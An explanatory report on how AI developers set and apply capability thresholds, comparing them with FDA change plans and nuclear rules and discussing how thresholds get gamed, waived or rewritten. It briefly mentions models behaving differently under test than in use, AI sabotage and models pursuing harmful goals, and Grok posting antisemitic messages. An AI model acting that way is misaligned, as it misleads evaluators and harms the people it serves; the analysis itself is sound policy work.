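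To measure that kind of help, researchers need to compare how people do the work with and without a model. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a "wet" laboratory, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials must be large to detect a moderate effect. If 20% of novices completed a task without a model and 30% completed it with one, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 75 in each group, they would fail to find one about 70% of the time.

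Such studies are also slow. Anthropic reported that by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. The delay matters more when the results are reassuring, because a trial showing that last year's model didn't help novices is weak evidence about this year's stronger model. If last year's model did help them, the new one probably does too.

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where a model has clearly approached a capability threshold but nobody can say whether it has definitively passed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for biology without first resolving the ambiguity. By its own account, Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards in such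 cases as a precaution.

The ASL-3 measures for models in use are mainly intended to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. This probably made caution easier, because adding an affordable filter by mistake harms a company much less than halting a model by mistake. A precaution that required a long pause would be a harder test of the same policy.

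Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it acted on suspicion instead, it wrote, its own uncertainty left it with a weak case. Other developers have still adopted similar caution. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, OpenAI was planning in December 2025 on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk.

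Firm findings are easier to reach in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can safely let a model attack a computer they control. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026 after the model had, among other things, found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. The equivalent test in biology would mean making a dangerous pathogen, which nobody can responsibly do, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins and argue about how much the results carry over.

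### Who decides, and what happens next

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends heavily on who interprets it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Test scores alone do not determine its finding. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

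At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the framework's thin governance section and reliance on internal judgment. At OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, the person with the most authority over the finding is also responsible for the company's revenue. This conflict of interest matters most when test results are ambiguous, because an executive can then choose the convenient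 interpretation without contradicting any evidence.

Once the company decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each one, and specify how well each safeguard must work. The advisory group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. When its staff judge whether the risk is acceptable, they may consider whether a rival's model has the same ability and weaker protections.

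Developers have often set thresholds for the most dangerous abilities without specifying the safeguards that reaching them would require. In 2023, Anthropic left its safeguards for levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It has since stopped listing controls for future models and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Google DeepMind says it may wait until a model reaches the relevant level before choosing specific measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for its Critical level either, but its default was to halt further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity in September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical. Waiting lets a developer use the latest knowledge about what works, but without a default like OpenAI's, it also means choosing safeguards when strict ones would be most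 expensive.

Even written safeguards can change around the time they are needed. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic expanded the group of insiders its security standard did not have to stop. It argued that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of users getting around the model's protections, not from an employee stealing the model. This may well be right, but an outsider who had relied on the earlier wording would have expected more protection.

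The last step is to decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop. OpenAI's advisers can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose tighter conditions, such as stronger safeguards or a more limited release. They aim to make their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours conditions over refusals. Google DeepMind's requirement to reduce the risk of misuse applies to releases outside the company and, for automated research only, to high-risk internal use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its firmest promises to delay now depend partly on what its competitors are doing.

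A release decision also has to hold for later versions of the model. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first outside release, but repeats the assessment for an updated version only if the update adds meaningful new abilities that could undermine the original case for release. Staff use lighter checks to decide whether it does, so if they are wrong, the updated model could cross a threshold without anyone running the full assessment.

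### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) measures twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs itself. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning for the score and suggestions for improvement.

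Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, a "peer ceiling" three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow well-tested governance practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The top scores were lowest for risk analysis, which suggests that even the best developers don't yet know how to do it well.

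Some of the companies' lowest scores were for the first steps of the threshold procedure. Most scored near zero on finding unidentified risks, because they look mainly for dangers already on their lists. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI systems were also underdeveloped, and often described research companies hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

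The totals are low partly because the comparison is with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. But the vagueness the study found is a problem by any standard. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing, an outsider can't predict what it will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

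A score for a written policy is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and cautioned that companies may not do what their documents describe. A company can earn marks for a precise promise it later breaks, but it earns none for a careful decision that no policy required. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos may be an example of such a decision. A company could also raise its score by copying the best paragraphs from its rivals' policies without changing how it tests its models.

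To judge conduct, outsiders would need to see the test results, the advice executives received and the reasons they gave for following or rejecting it. Anthropic has promised a limited outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review will not cover the substance of its decisions, so reviewers could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time but not that the report was right.

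## Plans that approve future changes in advance

A developer tests a model against its capability thresholds before release, then keeps changing it. Medical device regulators face the same difficulty with AI software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. The maker generally has to apply again before changing it significantly. This works for a hip implant, but less well for software that its maker wants to retrain whenever new scans arrive.

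In December 2022, Congress allowed device makers to submit a predetermined change plan along with a device, under section 360e–4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The device must be safe and effective without those changes, so a company can't win approval for a weak device by promising to improve it later. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed device or require the maker to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended. The plans are optional, as agency staff noted in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

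### What a plan contains

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts, and its 2025 reissue of the guidance kept all three. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows makers what reviewers expect.

The description of modifications lists each change and how often the maker expects to make changes, whether software or staff will make them, and whether every device will get them or only those at certain hospitals. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable ones include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving results for a patient group the device already serves.

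The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The maker fixes the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change, though it may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Although the plan is an advance commitment, the protocol should also cover how the maker will monitor the device in use, and the FDA suggests considering when to return to an earlier version.

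In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with each change to the unmodified device and weighs the benefits and risks. The maker also considers how one change affects another and the combined effect of all the changes.

### What falls outside

A change can fall outside a plan because the plan doesn't list it, or because the maker doesn't carry it out as the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer, so it must submit a new application to the FDA. In another, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add support for any smartphone whose camera meets a minimum specification. It may not add support for a heat-sensing camera or sell a version for patients to use themselves, because the plan covers neither.

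A maker in this position checks the FDA's ordinary rules on device changes, which usually require a new application before it can release the change. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) read the 2025 guidance the same way. A maker that releases the change without a required application risks having the FDA seize the product or seek a court order against its sale.

The FDA's example closest to frontier AI involves software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker retrains it under an approved plan and finds that the new version, unlike the old one, can predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker would need to submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In this case, the regulator learns of the new ability because the maker wants to advertise it. A frontier model that unexpectedly learned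 to find software flaws would be dangerous whether or not its developer disclosed it, so a plan for such a model would have to require a search for new abilities.

### Plans in use

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 with a change plan. The first version used only the scan. For the second, IMVARIA added another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the original for patients whose lung capacity isn't on record.

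Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions of the software on the same 300 patients. The share of patients with the disease whom the software identified rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share without it whom it correctly ruled out rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Either gain could be due to chance. The plan required the new version to meet the same preset targets for overall accuracy as the original and to be less than 10 percentage points worse than it, so IMVARIA didn't have to show an improvement. The new version stayed well within the 10-point margin, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The results call for some caution because IMVARIA's own staff took part in the study, but the company had committed to the margin beforehand.

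The engineering change was substantial, but the device still did the same job for the same patients. A plan can give a maker considerable freedom in how it changes its software if the plan specifies strictly what the changed software must do.

Most AI medical devices authorised by the FDA don't have these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 in radiology in 2025. These last two counts total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies can't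 all be counting the same thing. Poor records may be part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the preprint's reviewers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's database and the device's public summary.

The public descriptions of the plans are uneven. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans in the Dabek study covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts and a way of notifying users. The radiology preprint reports a mean documentation score of 5 on a scale of 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified how far performance could drift before the maker had to retrain the software. The FDA's reviewers see more than the public does, so the full plans may be better than the summaries suggest, but hospitals have only the summaries.

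Nobody has established why so few companies use the plans, but some seem to misunderstand them. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said companies still propose plans for changes that don't require a new application.

### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a US nuclear plant can make a change that nobody foresaw if it meets a set of criteria, whereas a device maker can use its plan only for the changes listed in it (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). The rule applies to changes to the plant or procedures described in the operator's safety analysis report, which sets out possible accidents and how the plant would withstand them.

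The operator must get its licence amended if the answer to any of eight questions is yes. Four concern whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the report already covers. Two concern whether it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two are whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and whether it departs from the report's methods of evaluation. The operator answers the questions itself, keeps a written evaluation, and sends a summary to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least every 24 months. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the eight questions.

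The San Onofre plant in California shows how this can go wrong. Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the plant's steam generators without prior approval, installing the last in January 2011. A year later one of them leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in more than 100 tubes. The leak released very little radiation, but the company closed the plant for good in 2013. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former NRC official told the agency's inspector general that the company should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The inspector general also found that NRC staff often reviewed operators' summaries of changes late, sometimes by a year or more.

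The NRC's own review was milder. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) called the problems with the 50.59 process "tangential to the technical cause", which was a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. Both accounts can be true, because an operator that relies on a faulty calculation can answer all eight questions honestly and still get them wrong. An outside reviewer might have caught the error, but the former official who said the NRC would have done so was speaking after the leak was known.

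### Changes "pre-determined" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

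The Act doesn't require separate approval for the list of changes, and many providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The provider can therefore be the only one to assess its plan before the product goes on sale. The exception doesn't apply to frontier models themselves, because general-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment. Other parts of the Act cover them, with requirements that the EU's code of practice sets out in more detail.

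### What carries over to frontier models

Several of these practices would work for a frontier model with little change. A developer could fix its tests and pass marks before it makes a change, and compare each version with the one it originally assessed. It could adapt the nuclear rule's question about new types of accident by checking whether a change creates a route to severe harm that the last assessment didn't consider. It could also treat switching tests as a change that needs approval, because otherwise a developer whose model did badly on one test could look for an easier one.

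Other parts depend on things that frontier AI lacks. The FDA generally requires that a changed device keep its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Nuclear operators judge an increase in risk against a safety analysis that engineers have built up over decades. The nearest equivalents in AI are safety cases and risk reports, which usually lack reliable estimates of how often an accident would happen. Somebody also has to approve the plan. Neither the US nor the EU has a general system for approving frontier models before release, so for now the approver would have to be the company's board or an outside body that the company agrees to obey.

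The most awkward difference is in what the tests must show. IMVARIA had to demonstrate that its new version performed at least as well as the old one, but a frontier developer would have to demonstrate that a new version had not improved at a few dangerous tasks. Its customers, meanwhile, pay for improvement at almost everything else, and the two kinds of improvement are hard to separate. For example, a model that gets better at finding errors in code will usually get better at finding flaws that an attacker could use.

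### When a changed model needs new tests

Leading developers once had numerical rules for when to retest a model. They based these on effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains from better algorithms.

| Policy | When new tests were or are due | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | Anthropic replaced this in 2024 |
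| Anthropic, 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic dropped this in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A rise of more than twofold in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | OpenAI dropped the figure in 2025 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Points the developer defines, and any change that seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable | Applies to companies that signed |

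Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the company measured the increase in effective compute from the last model it had fully assessed, so small updates accumulated. Three updates that each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6 would together have raised it about 4.1-fold, enough to require a new assessment. The time limit covered improvements that didn't show up in compute, such as better tools and prompting.

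Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces both triggers with a risk report every three to six months, plus a further analysis if the company releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report. OpenAI's 2025 framework also depends on judging whether a change is significant. The companies had a good reason to drop the numbers, because computing power had become a poor guide to ability. But a developer's staff can disagree indefinitely about what is significant, whereas they could have checked a fourfold increase with a calculation.

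The EU code has the most detailed terms still in use. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or access to tools. They must redo the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of what could undermine that case include further training, new tools and giving the model more computing power to answer. If a signatory's own change is the cause, the signatory must finish the assessment before releasing that change. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

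### A plan for one model

Suppose a developer's model scored 45 on a test of dangerous ability at its last full assessment. The alert score is 57 and the threshold is 80. The developer draws up a plan, and an outside panel approves it. Under the plan, a new version may not score more than 2 points above the previous version or more than 5 above the version the panel approved. It must also refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the approved version. Staff must use the same tests each time. If a version fails, the developer has to go back to the panel.

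| Change | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | Allowed, with a record | The model itself stays the same, and testers have already tried many prompts |
| Small fine-tune on customer-service conversations | Allowed after tests | The purpose is narrow, but training can weaken safeguards |
| Web access, for reading only | Allowed after tests | The full assessment included a version with a search tool |
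| Longer run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) | Fresh approval | The aim is greater ability, with no fixed end point |
| Successor model | Fresh approval | Results for the old model say little about the new one |

System prompts can cause harm, even though the plan allows new ones without tests. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, which the company blamed partly on instructions telling it not to worry about causing offence. A prompt can do that kind of damage quickly, but it is unlikely to give a model knowledge of virology that testers couldn't already get out of it. The developer can also reverse the change within minutes, so monitoring is a reasonable safeguard. A prompt that switched off a filter or connected a new tool would still need to go through the tests.

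The fine-tune needs tests because training for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. In one study, models trained to sound warmer gave worse medical advice. The plan also has to restrict the subject of the training data as well as the amount, because a short fine-tune on laboratory protocols for growing viruses could be more dangerous than a long one on French poetry.

Web access is the most borderline case. The developer can add it after tests, without fresh approval, only because the panel has already seen how the model performs with a search tool, much as the skin-lesion software can run on new phones whose cameras are good enough. If the original assessment had covered only a model without tools, web access would need fresh approval. So would letting the model fill in forms, send messages or run programs on other people's computers. A company that signed the EU code would also have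 to redo the full assessment if web access seriously weakened its case for the model's safety, even if its own plan allowed the change.

The first three changes suit a plan because the developer can describe the intended result beforehand and choose tests that would show if something had gone wrong. By contrast, staff usually extend a reinforcement learning run because the model keeps improving, and they don't know what it will be able to do at the end. The developer could limit the run by stopping to retest whenever the score rose by 2 points. That would control the abilities on its list, but not an unlisted one like the ability the FDA's patient monitor acquired. The panel could still agree in advance on how to assess a longer run, but it couldn't sensibly approve the outcome.

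FDA staff explained in the agency's webinar that a plan covers only the version of the device the agency authorised it with. Any significant change outside the plan requires a new application, and the maker has to establish its plan again. An AI developer could reuse much of its plan's text for a successor model, but the panel would need new test results to judge whether the old limits still made sense.

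### How small changes add up

Without the 5-point limit, the plan would be almost useless. A developer could release an update every week, each scoring 2 points above the last, and every update would pass, even as the model's score rose from 45 to the alert score of 57 in six weeks and past the threshold of 80 in eighteen. With the limit, the developer can release the first two updates, which bring the score to 49, but has to go back to the panel for the third, because a score of 51 would be 6 points above the approved version.

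The same thing can happen to a medical device whose performance declines. Suppose each update to a device like Fibresolve lowers its detection rate by 3 points, and the test measures that drop to within 5 points. Compared with the previous version, each update has a worst plausible loss of 8 points, which is within the 10-point margin. Compared with the original, the second update has a worst plausible loss of 11 points and fails. Testing against both versions, as the FDA recommends, would catch this decline. Congress added a similar protection for devices cleared by showing they are equivalent to one already on the market. Under the U.S. Code, a company has to make that comparison with the marketed device as it was before any changes under a plan.

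The nuclear rule is weaker on this point. An operator measures each change against a safety report that already includes its earlier changes, so the baseline moves. When the NRC was revising the rule in 1999, its staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. A separate ceiling applied to particular accidents. After *n* changes of the maximum size, the share of the original gap remaining would be

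0.9ⁿ

so ten changes would use up about 65% of it. The plant would never quite reach the limit, but it could lose most of its safety margin without applying for an amendment on those grounds. An advisory committee to the NRC objected that the staff had not justified the 10% figure and questioned how they would manage incremental changes.

Even with a fixed baseline, risk can build up through chance and through interactions between changes. If each weekly update had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the probability of at least one such fault in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. A model might also be safe with web access or after a fine-tune, but not with both. A plan with five optional changes allows 26 combinations of two or more, and one with ten allows 1,013. No developer will test them all, which is a good reason to keep the list of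 changes short.

Both problems are reasons for a full reassessment at regular intervals, even if each change was small and passed its tests. Anthropic's old six-month trigger served this purpose, and the EU code's six-monthly reports partly do. After a full reassessment, the panel can approve the current version as the new baseline, which gives the developer another 5 points to use. If the panel did this automatically, the score could rise from 45 to 80 in seven steps. The panel therefore has to decide at each reset how much of the remaining distance to the threshold the developer may use.

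## How thresholds are gamed, waived and rewritten

Capability thresholds can fail without anyone breaking a rule. A developer may pass the tests without making the model any safer, invoke a waiver clause, or rewrite the policy before the threshold takes effect. Similarly, a panel that resets a baseline too generously can use up a safety margin.

### Meeting the letter of a rule

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. Demand for money in Britain had been fairly predictable until the authorities began to rely on it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

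Once a high score on a capability test can delay a launch, staff have a reason to prefer tests and definitions that produce a low one, and they may do so without noticing. Suppose a model's true score is 83, the threshold is 80, and test results scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 5. A single test will put the model below the threshold 27% of the time. If staff run four independent tests and find reasons to trust the lowest score, the figure rises to 72%, without anyone falsifying a result.

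Weak testing has the same effect. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. For example, a model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so whether it reaches a pass mark of 50% depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps.

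Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that staff had replaced the policy's autonomy tests with others they considered better. The lapses were small, and the company disclosed them itself. But it then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That is plausible, but if a company loosens a rule whenever staff find it hard to follow, the rule soon stops constraining them.

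Legal scholars have studied the same problem in written rules. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer explained that lawmakers use something easy to check as a stand-in for what they care about, so a rule will always catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A rule is misspecified when the stand-in is poor. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) added that people look for the cases a rule gets wrong. Kaplow's cost comparison suggests that a rule can safely ignore rare cases, but a rare transaction that the law taxes too lightly won't stay rare, because advisers will sell it to their clients. Weisbach therefore favoured backing up tax rules with broad anti-abuse standards.

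A proxy for danger can also become unreliable without anyone trying to evade the rule, as training computation did. Models may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, so even a careful tester can get a misleading score.

A badly aimed rule also draws effort away from things it doesn't mention. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that the company's attempt to meet its ASL-3 security standard focused on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

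Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others thought it required less, and Karnofsky thinks the company could probably have met that lower standard without the new limits. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to something close to the lower one.

### Waiver clauses

When METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that developers include an escape clause, because careful companies might otherwise slow down while careless ones went ahead as fast as they could. According to the conditions Karnofsky quotes from METR, a developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

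Anthropic's first clause was also strict, but developers have since written less demanding ones. GovAI traces Anthropic's clause through the early versions of the company's policy, where it appeared in a footnote. OpenAI put its own clause in the main text of its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Policy | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
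| Anthropic, 2024 | If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | If it rigorously confirms that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
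| Anthropic, 2026 | It needs no waiver for the strictest safeguards, because it promises them only in certain competitive situations | Explain its reasoning if it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current clauses treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done before it can relax its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic will rarely have such evidence because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and without it the duty to delay doesn't apply. The duty also ends when the company no longer believes it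 has a significant lead.

Anthropic's clauses can also raise standards. According to GovAI, the company promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival means little if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be ahead. The main protection is the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, but a developer can meet that condition too easily. Suppose five companies sell similar models with weak safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe would be 10% with any one of the models on the market, 11.5% with four and 12% with all five. Each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, but if all five keep selling for that reason, the risk stays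 at 12%.

Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis". It has promised that if it relies on such an analysis when industry-wide risk is high, it will publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it sees in continuing, and the steps it has taken to alert the public and encourage regulation. This keeps part of METR's original idea, but Anthropic can meet these commitments and still go ahead.

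### What changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the company's thresholds or already had the safeguards required for those thresholds. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

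Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are still demanding, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the threshold for automated research, for example, it recommends that a developer be able to show that even malicious insiders couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's controls bind everyone up to the chief executive.

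Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises of regular risk reports, some outside review, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also revised its thresholds.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | One threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and a higher one for dramatically faster progress | A single threshold, based on dramatically faster progress |
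| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together | Separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, and none for radiological or nuclear |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A new threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under "active assessment", with no formal threshold | No mention |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |

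The first change was awkwardly timed, because it removed the entry-level researcher threshold just as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The practical loss may have been small, since the company was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models.

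Anthropic's rewrite weakened its promises about future, more dangerous models, but GovAI found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including the filters that block dangerous content and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

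Anthropic also blamed its ambiguous tests, which had weakened its case for government action when Washington was more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's third reason was that no single firm could provide the safeguards its higher levels seemed to require. It cited a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

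These reasons support different remedies. If tests are ambiguous, a developer could lower its thresholds or act on suspicion, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. If a safeguard is impossible, Anthropic would have waited under the old policy until it became possible. Only the argument about rivals is a reason not to wait, so the case for dropping the pause depends mostly on whether a pause by one company would do any good.

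### The incentive not to declare a threshold met

Karnofsky also defends the rewrite by arguing that, even at a company with no rivals, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold will be reluctant to declare that it has if doing so would place a heavy burden on the company.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed. If the model has crossed and the developer does nothing, the developer expects to lose *L*. If it declares the threshold met, the policy requires measures that cost it *D*. Assuming those measures would prevent the loss, declaring is worthwhile for the developer only if

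p × L > D

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *D*/*L*. With *L* at 20, a filter that costs 1 is worth adding once the developer is 5% sure that the model has crossed. If the policy requires a pause that costs 15, the developer has to be 75% sure, and current tests rarely justify that much confidence. If the pause costs more than 20, the developer will never want to declare the threshold met, whatever the tests show. A harsher consequence can therefore make a policy less likely to take effect.

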